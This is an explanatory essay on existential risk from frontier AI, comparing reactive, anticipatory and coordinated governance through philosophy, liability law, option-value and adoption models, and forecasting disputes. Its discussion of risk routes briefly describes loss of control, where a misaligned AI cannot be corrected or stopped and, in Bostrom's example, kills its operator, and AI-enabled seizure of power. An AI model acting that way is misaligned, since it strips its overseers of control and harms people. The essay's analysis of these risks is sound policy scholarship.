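# Why existential-risk arguments favour coordinated over reactive governance of frontier AI

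## What do "reactive" and "coordinated" governance of frontier AI mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable current artificial intelligence models. Its governance includes the laws, technical standards, company policies and agreements that limit how developers build and release those models. Since the early 2000s some philosophers, and more recently some people inside the AI companies, have argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. Several of them conclude that rules have to come before the harm and that the leading developers have to accept limits together. Critics dispute the danger, the need to act early and the need to act jointly, often for unrelated reasons, and the debate is hard to follow without clear definitions.

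### Existential risk

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* classifies risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly they would harm each person. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is "endurable" if people can recover from the harm or find ways to live with it, and "terminal" if the harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, threatening to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

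Most disasters, including some very bad ones, are not existential. Bostrom classed major global recessions, moderate global warming, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, meaning that humanity could eventually recover from them. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities under attack, but it would not be existential by his definition.

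The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential risk more briefly in *The Precipice*, as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a permanent collapse of civilisation or a bad political order that humanity could never escape. A new dark age would not count if it ended, however terrible it was.

The two definitions differ slightly in whose future they cover. Bostrom's covers intelligent life from Earth, which could in principle include machines. Ord's covers humanity, though in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* he adds that he does not mean to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, goes further and allows that the replacement of humans by another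 kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if those beings are intelligent and sentient. Arguments about AI policy seldom depend on this possibility. In them, "existential risk" mostly means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

The word "permanent" in that sentence is hard to apply. Greaves imagines an observer just after an AI-assisted dictatorship has taken over the world. The regime looks unshakeable, but the observer cannot be certain that it will last, or therefore that an existential catastrophe has happened. Anyone making policy beforehand knows even less. In practice, governments have to use probabilities to distinguish recoverable from unrecoverable harm, because they would never act if they waited for proof of permanence.

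Writers describe three main routes by which AI could lead to such an outcome. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an older article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, mentions all three. One is loss of control, in which people build a system more capable than themselves, find that its goals differ from theirs, and cannot correct or stop it. Bostrom's example is a machine that, told to solve a mathematical problem, converts the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Another is misuse for mass harm, such as using AI to design a virus deadlier than any natural one. The third is concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to take control of the world and nobody can ever remove it. These routes do not get equal attention. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report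 groups the risks of general-purpose AI under malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as damage to labour markets and human autonomy, with no separate heading for concentration of power.

### Acting after harm and acting before it

Reactive governance means making or tightening rules after a harm has occurred and people have understood it. For example, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later the US Congress set up a federal agency with power over the whole airspace. This approach works well when accidents are small relative to the society that suffers them and investigators can find the cause.

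Even then, reactive governance has a weakness, which Ord described to the news site Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). Learning by trial and error depends on people still feeling the last error, he said, and political will fades after a couple of election cycles, or sometimes generations. He used this to explain why countries had prepared so badly for a pandemic that experts had predicted. Bostrom rejected the reactive approach outright for existential risks, arguing that nobody would be left in a position to learn.

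Anticipatory governance means making rules before a harm occurs, based on forecasts, tests and reasoning. In drug approval, for example, a company must run trials and persuade a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Patients have to wait for the medicine in the meantime.

Hardly any real regime is purely reactive or purely coordinated. In 1938, the United States began to require evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold. A poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people the year before, so this anticipatory system began as a reaction. Aviation regulators certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, then revise the rules when an accident shows what they missed.

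Governments can react to evidence of danger as well as to harm, and this further mixture of approaches matters a good deal for AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, proposes roughly this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wants limited rules now and much stronger ones if clearer signs of imminent, concrete danger appear. This is anticipatory governance, since the strong rules would still precede the catastrophe, but it depends on when the evidence appears and on legislators acting quickly once it does. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, the talking tree who takes a day to say hello. It notes that four years ago AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software produced inside the big AI companies.

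### Coordination, and who would do it

Coordination means that developers or governments act on shared rules, each partly because the others do. Two companies coordinate if each postpones a model because the other has promised to, but not if each does so because it has found a fault in its own model.

Coordinated governance might involve only companies, as when rival firms agree to adopt a common safety standard, or only governments, as with a treaty. It might also involve both, as most of the calls for pacing (deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance) that attracted attention in 2026 proposed. Companies would agree on limits, and a government would permit, broker or enforce the agreement.

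"Coordinated" is therefore not the opposite of "reactive", although people often set the two words against each other. The opposite of reactive is anticipatory, and the opposite of coordinated is unilateral. All four combinations exist or have serious advocates:

| | One authority or company acts alone | Several act on shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| After the harm | A country tightens its aviation rules following a crash | Governments agree in 1987 to phase down ozone-destroying chemicals, two years after scientists report a hole in the ozone layer |
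| Before the harm | A national regulator tests drugs before sale | Developers and governments agree on limits for frontier AI before a catastrophe |

The argument from existential risk supports the bottom right-hand box. Getting there from the top left means changing both the row and the column, and each change needs its own reasons.

Coordination would have to involve the frontier developers, meaning the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time. Membership in this group changes as some developers catch up and others fall back. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly qualify, but other cases are less certain. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, counts SpaceXAI among the leading companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports on a July letter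 from employees of frontier companies and names Meta alongside the first three. One prominent signatory of that letter is chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a smaller firm. Whether the leading Chinese developers qualify depends on how far behind the best model a developer can be and still count. An agreement would have to settle such cases in writing, probably with a threshold of computing power or measured capability, because a developer that fell just outside its scope could keep going while those it covered held back.

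### The argument in steps

No single author states the whole argument in exactly this form, but the following version has the premises that its defenders need.

1. Advanced AI has a real chance of causing an existential catastrophe.
2. Nobody could undo such a catastrophe, or use its lessons to prevent it.
3. Smaller harms and other warnings will not reliably come early enough, and clearly enough, for rules made in response to them to prevent the catastrophe.
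4. Precautions taken in advance would reduce the danger by enough to justify what they cost.

*First conclusion: limits on frontier AI should come before the harm.*

5. Serious precautions slow a developer down or raise its costs, and a developer that takes them alone loses ground to rivals that do not.
6. A catastrophe caused by any one developer would fall on everyone, so restraint by one developer leaves much of the danger in place.
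7. Enough of the developers that matter would join shared rules, and the parties could check that the others were keeping them.
8. Shared rules would not do comparable harm of their own, for example by suppressing competition or by letting the largest companies write the law.
9. No single authority could impose the same limits on all the developers that matter.

*Second conclusion: developers and governments should adopt those limits together.*

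The first inference, from premises 1 to 4, is that we should act early because an existential catastrophe would be irreversible. This does not depend on catastrophe being likely. 80,000 Hours calculates that, with 10 billion people alive in the middle of the century, a 3% chance of extinction from all causes amounts to 300 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. The same article cites Ord's rough guess of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years. There is no body of past cases to support such a figure, and 80,000 Hours concedes that people who choose to study these risks probably lean towards high estimates. Bostrom argues that a decision made under this sort of uncertainty has to rest on the best estimate available at the time. For example, some of those who worked on the first atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists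 now know that it could not have done so, but on Bostrom's account the first test was still an existential risk at the time.

Premise 2 adds less than it seems to, because an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition. A critic who believes that people would recover from even the worst AI disaster should reject premise 1. The argument depends much more on premises 3 and 4. If an irreversible harm approached slowly and obviously, people would have time to react, and if no precaution could prevent it, they would have no reason to take any.

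The second inference, from competition to acting together, hardly depends on irreversibility. Fishing boats that share a stock of cod have the same problem, since each boat that holds back leaves more for the others. Both inferences appear in older work. Bostrom lists the failure of trial and error as one feature of existential risks and separately says that markets may provide too little protection against them because the benefit goes to everybody. Ord writes that such risks call for foresight and for coordination across the globe and between generations. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter, applies the competition argument to AI, saying that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

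Someone can accept the first conclusion and reject the second. The clearest example is a person who wants one government to legislate. A US federal statute could bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on the same day, without any of them needing a promise from the others. This person may well agree that competition stops companies from slowing down by themselves, and think that legislation is the right remedy. They reject premise 9, and the strength of their position depends mostly on whether developers outside American jurisdiction are close enough to the frontier to matter.

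A lawsuit of September 2026 shows the same split. Four paying subscribers to AI services accuse those four companies of illegally agreeing to slow development. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, also considers the stakes existential. He says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety, and concludes that the companies should not be the ones to make the deal.

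The other main objections also target different premises. People who find the catastrophe scenarios far-fetched reject premise 1, which removes the support for both conclusions. Those who expect accidents to teach regulators, as crashes taught aviation, reject premise 3, that warnings cannot be relied on. Those who point to delayed medicines or forgone growth dispute the trade-off in premise 4. Amodei has some sympathy with this last objection, warning that regulation can destroy economic value, often backfires, and may coerce sceptics who turn out to have been right.

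The collusion objection and the worry that established companies would shape the rules to keep newcomers out both challenge premise 8, the claim that shared rules do no comparable harm. Even if either succeeded completely, the case for early rules would survive, though somebody other than the companies would have to write them. The fear that China or some other outsider would race ahead mainly challenges premise 7, the claim that enough of the developers that matter would join. Unlike the complaints about collusion, it also challenges premise 4. If restraint by the members of an agreement only passed the lead to a less careful developer, the precautions would provide less safety than that premise assumes. A single government considering early legislation without an agreement would face the same problem.

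## Why is waiting for harm so costly when the harm cannot be undone?

People have learned to manage most dangers by living through them. Cars, factories and epidemics killed many people, and survivors changed their habits and laws. Bostrom argues that this experience shaped human instincts and institutions, and that almost none of it involved a threat to the species, so nobody has had practice with one.

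### When the first error is the last

Reactive governance relies on trial and error, so it fails if a mistake causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to try again. It also fails if a mistake leads to a permanent dictatorship built on AI. Billions of people would still be alive, and many of them might understand how it had come about, but they would have no second attempt.

Bostrom infers that governments would have to anticipate new types of threat and make moral and economic sacrifices to prevent them. He is not confident that they will. People may find it hard to take a danger seriously when nobody has seen it happen, and foresight does not guarantee action. He points out that observers predicted the US-Soviet nuclear arms race, but it still happened.

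Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) puts more weight on the size of the loss. He argues that many theories of value imply that even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value, because the entire future of humanity is at stake. He proposes a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. People can worry about extinction without valuing the future this way, but the size of the loss affects how much precaution is worth taking, and someone who cares only about people now alive will want less.

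The trial-and-error argument only rules out learning from the final catastrophe. Airlines can learn from a crash because they have other planes to make safer, and people could learn from smaller AI failures in the same way. Whether they will learn comparable lessons in time is an empirical question, which cannot be settled by the irreversibility of the final catastrophe alone.

### What a clean record is worth

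Years of warnings about AI without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction. Cicero illustrates this problem with a story about the philosopher Diagoras. When a friend showed him paintings of sailors who had prayed to the gods and survived a storm, Diagoras replied that there were no paintings of the ones who had drowned.

Suppose a technology is either perfectly safe or has a 50% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Anyone who checks its record after ten years will find it clean, because otherwise nobody would be left to check. Since an observer would see a clean record in either case, it gives them no reason to favour either possibility.

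Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Some hold that observers should also treat their own survival as evidence, since they were more likely to survive if the technology was safe. On that view, ten years without a catastrophe reduce the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from a half to a third. The disagreement only concerns extinction. People would still be around to record the rise of a permanent dictatorship, so the absence of one is ordinary evidence.

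Even if survival counts in full as evidence of safety, the record is weak because it is short. Twenty years without a catastrophe rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only an annual risk above about 14%. The early years of any such record for AI also cover much weaker systems than the current ones. Physicists sometimes have better evidence. Some have wondered whether particle accelerators could set off a disaster, and Bostrom reports the reassuring reply that cosmic rays naturally produce collisions with far higher energy densities. Frontier AI models have no natural counterpart with a record of billions of years.

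### Why the threat of lawsuits falls short

Even people who take the danger seriously might prefer to let companies use their own judgment and pay for whatever harm they cause. This approach is partly preventive, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. The company also knows its own products better than any official does.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the legal scholar Steven Shavell worked out when this arrangement is good enough. He compared legal liability with safety regulation on four points: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether a party could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Liability has the advantage when private parties know more about the risk, and regulation has it when a party could not pay in full or would never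 be sued.

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts this into a simple model. Each party spends money on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. The ideal amount minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a party that fears only lawsuits replaces the harm *h* with a smaller figure, *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the probability that someone sues and *y* is what the party owns, the most a court can collect.

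For example, suppose a company with $10 billion in assets might cause $1 trillion of harm, with even odds that anyone would sue. The company will take only as much care as a $5 billion harm would warrant, half a percent of the true figure. Liability insurance does not solve this problem, because a company has little reason to pay premiums for losses it would never have to bear.

After an extinction there would be no plaintiff and no court, so *q* is zero and liability creates no incentive to be careful. Executives have other reasons to be careful, including the wish to stay alive. Liability would work only slightly better against a permanent seizure of power, since whoever had seized it would presumably control the courts.

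Regulation is also imperfect in Shavell's model, because the regulator does not know how much harm each party could do and so has to set one standard for all of them. The best uniform standard suits a party of average risk, so it makes safer parties take too much care and lets more dangerous ones take too little. For most risks, Shavell therefore recommends combining regulation with liability. The standard can then be somewhat lower than under regulation alone, because the fear of lawsuits leads riskier parties to exceed it. Once *q* or *y* is low enough, however, nobody does more than the standard requires, so regulation alone works as well as the combination and better than liability alone.

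Existential risk from AI is an extreme case of this sort, but most harms from AI are not. A patient who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot can sue a company with plenty of money. Shavell (2012) later identified a further advantage of the negligence rule for such harms. Under this rule, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it does so only after harm has occurred, which costs less than checking everybody's conduct all the time. His work therefore supports setting rules in advance for the catastrophic risks of frontier models, but not for every use of AI.

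The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts extend liability by awarding punitive damages in survivable cases where the same carelessness could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. Companies would then pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe that might leave no courts to hold them liable. The proposal is clever, but it works only if suitable smaller accidents happen first and judges can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not occur.

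### The value of keeping a choice open

There may be good reason to postpone a decision that risks a loss nobody could compensate for. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the problem with two periods and one tract of land. The owner can develop the land now, which is permanent, or preserve it and decide again later. The owner is uncertain about the future benefits today but will know them by the start of the second period.

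In an example with invented numbers, developed land will be worth 100 in the second period. Preserved land will be worth either 40 or 140, with equal probability, depending on whether a rare plant that grows there turns out to have a medical use. The average for preserved land is 90, so an owner who compares averages will develop. An owner who waits will develop if the plant is useless, for 100, and preserve if it is valuable, for 140, which averages 120. The option to wait is therefore worth 20, and waiting is the better choice as long as the owner gives up less than 20 by not developing in the first period.

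Option value is the expected value of choosing after the facts are known, minus the expected value of the choice that looks best now. It is never negative, because an owner who learns something new can always ignore it and make the original choice. Even an owner who is indifferent to risk should pay for it.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision is valuable only because the decision maker learns something by waiting, a condition that people who invoke option value in politics tend to leave out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise says that option value requires an opportunity to gather information, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

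Publishing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is much like the case of Fisher's land. A developer can keep the parameters private for another year and still publish them afterwards, but once it publishes them, it cannot get them back from everyone who has copied them. The delay may well be worthwhile if the developer spends the year testing what the model could help people do. If it does nothing with the model, it loses a year of use and learns very little.

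### A break-even calculation

The same idea gives a rough test for whether to delay a dangerous technology. The numbers below are invented to show how the test works and are not estimates for AI.

Suppose that going ahead with a new system causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, and that the catastrophe would cost *L*. A delay costs *c*. If the danger is real, the delay gives people a chance *d* of finding it and averting it. Going ahead has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Waiting has an expected loss of *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, since the danger may survive the delay. Waiting is therefore better when

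*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If *L* is 1,000, *c* is 5 and *d* is 0.5, holding the technology back is worthwhile when *p* is greater than 5 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), which is 1%. If people could halt the harm after 5% of the loss, as they might by grounding an aircraft or recalling a medicine, the loss would fall to 50 and *p* would have to exceed 20%. A regulator could reasonably let a technology go ahead at a probability of 10% if the harm is recoverable, but hold one back at 2% if it is not.

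The break-even probability is just as sensitive to what the delay achieves:

| Chance that the delay finds and averts the danger (*d*) | Break-even *p* if the full loss of 1,000 occurs | Break-even *p* if people halt the harm at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 20% |
| 10% | 5% | Waiting never pays |
| 2% | 25% | Waiting never pays |
| 0% | Waiting never pays | Waiting never pays |

The bottom row matters most for AI policy. If we learn nothing by waiting, we only postpone the same gamble and forgo benefits in the meantime, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Anyone who defends delay therefore has to explain what researchers, evaluators or governments would do with the time. Forecasters disagree enormously about *p*, and *c* depends on what people would forgo. Most public argument is about these two, but *d* deserves at least as much attention.

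The test also eventually favours ending the delay. Suppose that *p* starts at 2% and researchers find no danger during a first delay. They would have had an even chance of finding a real one, so *p* falls to about 1.01%. A second delay on the same terms is barely worthwhile. If they again find nothing, *p* falls to about 0.5%, and going ahead is better than waiting longer. This assumes that each delay is as informative as the one before it, which may be optimistic, since researchers usually run their most promising tests first.

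### A model of gradual adoption

The break-even test treats the decision as all or nothing, but a society can adopt a technology in some places before others. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman model this more realistic choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), which they wrote partly in response to calls to slow or pause AI.

Their imaginary economy has many sectors, all using an old technology. A new technology improves faster and can replace the old one in any sector. It may also turn out to have seriously harmful uses (a "disaster"), but nobody knows at the start whether it will. If a disaster happens, each sector already using the new technology may be unable to switch back, and the damage there is proportional to the technology's capabilities. The economists give the example of secondary schools, where language models may be impossible to remove even after it becomes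 clear that they harm learning.

People in the model learn simply by waiting. As time passes without a disaster, they become more confident that none is coming. A planner who weighs all the gains and losses moves a sector to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. The planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

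Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt a new technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster will come. In their numerical example, they assume a 20% chance at the start that a disaster lies ahead. They doubled a median expert estimate of about 10% for existential risk to allow for lesser misuses. If the disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. Under their formula, only about 3% of sectors switch in the first 20 years, and nearly 30% have switched by year 30.

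With growth of 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth favours slower adoption only when the damage from a disaster would exceed what the new technology produces. There are two reasons for this effect. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a faster-improving technology would do more harm in a disaster if it could not be abandoned. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of their total value. When the damage is smaller, faster growth favours faster adoption, though still not all at once.

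The case for delay depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. The planner is risk-neutral, so risk aversion does not explain the delay. As with Fisher's land, waiting is worthwhile because it gives the planner a chance to learn before making a choice that can't be reversed.

In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They can also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to use it. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm it ignores would correct this, but the authorities would need to know a great deal about every sector. A cruder alternative is to keep the technology out of the most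 dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, under their assumptions, some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone.

It is less clear how much of this applies to existential risk. The disaster in the economists' model costs several times a sector's output, but it leaves behind an economy and people who can assess the damage. Growing more confident with each year that passes without a disaster makes sense for harm of that kind, but for extinction it runs into the problem with clean records. The model is also about the use of a technology, whereas some of the feared catastrophes could begin inside the company that builds it, before any sector has adopted it. The model therefore fits misuse and entrenched social harms better than loss of control. The economists also warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that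 the right parameter values are very uncertain.

Their most contested assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology and are more likely to discover it the more they use it.

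In a simple version of his model, a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average, so a planner who could learn nothing would refuse. But full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the planner stops. If it is safe, which has a probability of 70%, the planner gets another benefit of 1. Even after some discounting of the future, that chance of a further benefit outweighs the expected loss of 0.2, so the sensible policy is to adopt the technology quickly and learn whether it is harmful.

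This works because the planner can stop. Gans finds that when adoption is permanent, an optimistic planner should hold back, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. A pessimistic planner may still want to adopt a little, because that is the only way to learn whether adopting more would be safe.

Gans has a good point about many of the harms that worry people now. A laboratory test can show whether a medicine damages the liver, but it can hardly show how a generation of students will respond to chatbots or what a new algorithm will do to a social network. Keeping AI out of use could mean waiting a long time and learning very little about these harms. But Gans is mainly concerned with jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity, not extinction. Use is an unacceptable way to learn about a harm that nobody survives, so the useful information has to come from other sources, such as laboratory tests,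 theory or smaller failures with the same cause. In the break-even test, *d* therefore has to be well above zero without relying on information from the catastrophe itself.

Gans also finds that, when people learn by using a technology, preparing to limit its harm reduces the value of learning early. A society with good defences against cyberattacks, for example, has less to gain from discovering exactly how dangerous a model is. Such preparation can also move a case from the middle column of the break-even table to the right-hand one, but only if people can still halt the harm at some stage.

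### When precaution is hard to undo

The delay discussed so far is temporary, and people can end it when they like. Real regulation is often harder to end. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and the ban was still in force fifty years later. Agencies and companies adapt to a rule, and some come to depend on it.

The OECD points out that spending on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, is also irreversible. If a government requires such spending as a precaution and the danger turns out to be imaginary, the money cannot be recovered. Economists who study pollutants that build up over time have found that this sunk cost weakens the case for acting early to prevent irreversible environmental damage, and that no general rule determines which consideration should take priority.

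Some forgone benefits are also lost for good. If AI would have helped to find a cure in 2030 and a delay moves it to 2032, some patients will die in between. Their deaths count fully towards *c*, though how large *c* is for AI is a separate question. These losses are as permanent as those of an existential catastrophe, but they differ in scale and in what remains afterwards.

A permanent precaution could itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's classification includes "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity can never develop much further. A worldwide, unbreakable ban on advanced AI might be an example, if humanity's best possible future depends on the technology. A temporary delay could also expose people to a danger that better AI would have helped them avoid, such as an engineered pandemic. Suppose the delay in the break-even test raises the chance of another, equally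 bad catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected loss from the delay then rises from 5 to 15, and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 3%.

These complications lead to a well-known dispute about the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against serious harm before there is proof. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak form of the principle. It says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people object to that. Under stronger forms, a possible harm is enough to justify regulation, and whoever wants to go ahead has to prove that the activity is safe.

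The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it gives no guidance. Every option carries risks, including regulation, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids everything. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more pollution from coal. Long trials protect some patients from a new drug's side effects but leave others without the drug. Applied to AI, the strong principle would forbid both releasing a powerful model, because somebody might use it to design a virus, and withholding it, because somebody else might need it to design the vaccine.

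Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find the precautionary principle useful even if it is empty. People notice some risks and overlook others. They fear dangers they can easily picture, mind a loss more than a gain they never received, and tend to trust nature more than technology. The principle then seems to have a clear implication because they overlook the risks of taking precautions. This is a fair warning to both sides of the AI debate, since a rogue machine and a sick child waiting for a cure are both easy to picture.

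In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defended two narrower principles of precaution. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not yet know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. This principle turns Arrow and Fisher's option value into a legal rule. He also recommends special attention to the worst case when it would be catastrophic, partly because people underestimate the expected loss from a small chance of disaster, and partly because regulators sometimes cannot estimate its probability. Both principles have limits, because the worst case may be very unlikely, eliminating it has costs, and regulation can itself cause irreversible harm.

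This narrower version seems to withstand his own objection, at least for short delays. Delaying a model and releasing it can both cause permanent losses, but a government can still release a model after a six-month delay, whereas it has no further choices after an existential catastrophe. The difference shrinks as the delay gets longer and disappears if the delay becomes a ban that nobody can repeal.

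Biologists came close to the better kind of delay in the 1970s. In 1974 a group of them called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met the following year to agree on conditions under which most of the work could resume, and the United States government relaxed its guidelines over the next several years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. Nobody had to prove beforehand that the research was harmless, and the scientists used the time to work out how to contain it. A halt to AI development in which nobody examined the models would satisfy the strong precautionary principle more easily than Sunstein's narrower one, and it would fail the break-even test at any value of *p*.

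## Can governance wait for better evidence or warning signs?

Some opponents of early rules agree that a delay is worthwhile only if people learn from it, and they apply the same test to legislation. They argue that nobody yet knows enough about how AI might cause a catastrophe for legislators to restrict the right things. They would rather collect evidence, prepare society for harm of any kind, and tighten the rules once there is something definite to respond to. If they are right that warnings will come in time, the case for early limits on frontier AI fails, however bad the catastrophe would be.

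### Why some experts would wait

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made this case most fully, beginning with *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They think it may transform society, but over decades, because people have to build products, reorganise workplaces and change laws before a new capability has much effect. If they are right, people will encounter many of AI's problems before those problems grow large.

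They also doubt that regulators can identify the risks of such a general technology before people use it. For example, a law that labels insurance a "high-risk" use of AI would cover software that reads scanned forms, which hardly matters to customers, as well as software that decides their claims.

Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes an intervention as more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of harm nobody has demonstrated, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They do not rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for them. In one of their examples, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would use it to hide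 their messages. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, raised a related worry in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They object that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars has defined the field around its own values and some very speculative claims. Governments could use the threat of extinction to justify exceptional powers. Bostrom, for instance, has discussed worldwide surveillance and preventive policing as possible protection against technologies that would let almost anyone destroy civilisation. A state with those powers might become the permanent dictatorship that people who worry about existential risk want to avoid. Cremer and Kemp want democratic scrutiny of such proposals.

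These are good reasons to distrust drastic measures, but much weaker reasons to distrust mild ones. A law requiring developers to report serious accidents has little in common with worldwide surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves place voluntary pre-release testing low on their scale, and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare.

### Estimates that differ a hundredfold

Anyone who wants to restrict AI because of existential risk needs some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has one. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past records. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, using well-understood physics. There is no comparable record or theory for human extinction through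 AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement.

Their judgements differ enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections. The participants made forecasts alone and in teams, and spent months trying to persuade one another, with prize money for success. They gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

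| | Lowest quarter gave at most | Median | Highest quarter gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds, and more recent estimates have not settled the matter. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). He called this a personal estimate and considered current models low-risk. His figure is more than 25 times the superforecasters' median and covers a much shorter period.

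A disagreement this large can reverse a decision. In the hypothetical break-even example, a delay with an even chance of averting the danger was worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeded 1%. The AI experts' median estimate is above that threshold, and the superforecasters' is below it.

We cannot use track records to decide whose estimates of rare dangers to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably that this person was the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with a common scoring method, and about a trillion with another. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers many times over without anyone being able to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting.

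If they have to choose, they trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, but later events give some reason to hesitate. On average, the tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups misjudged how fast the technology would advance, though underestimating AI's mathematical ability is not the same as underestimating its danger.

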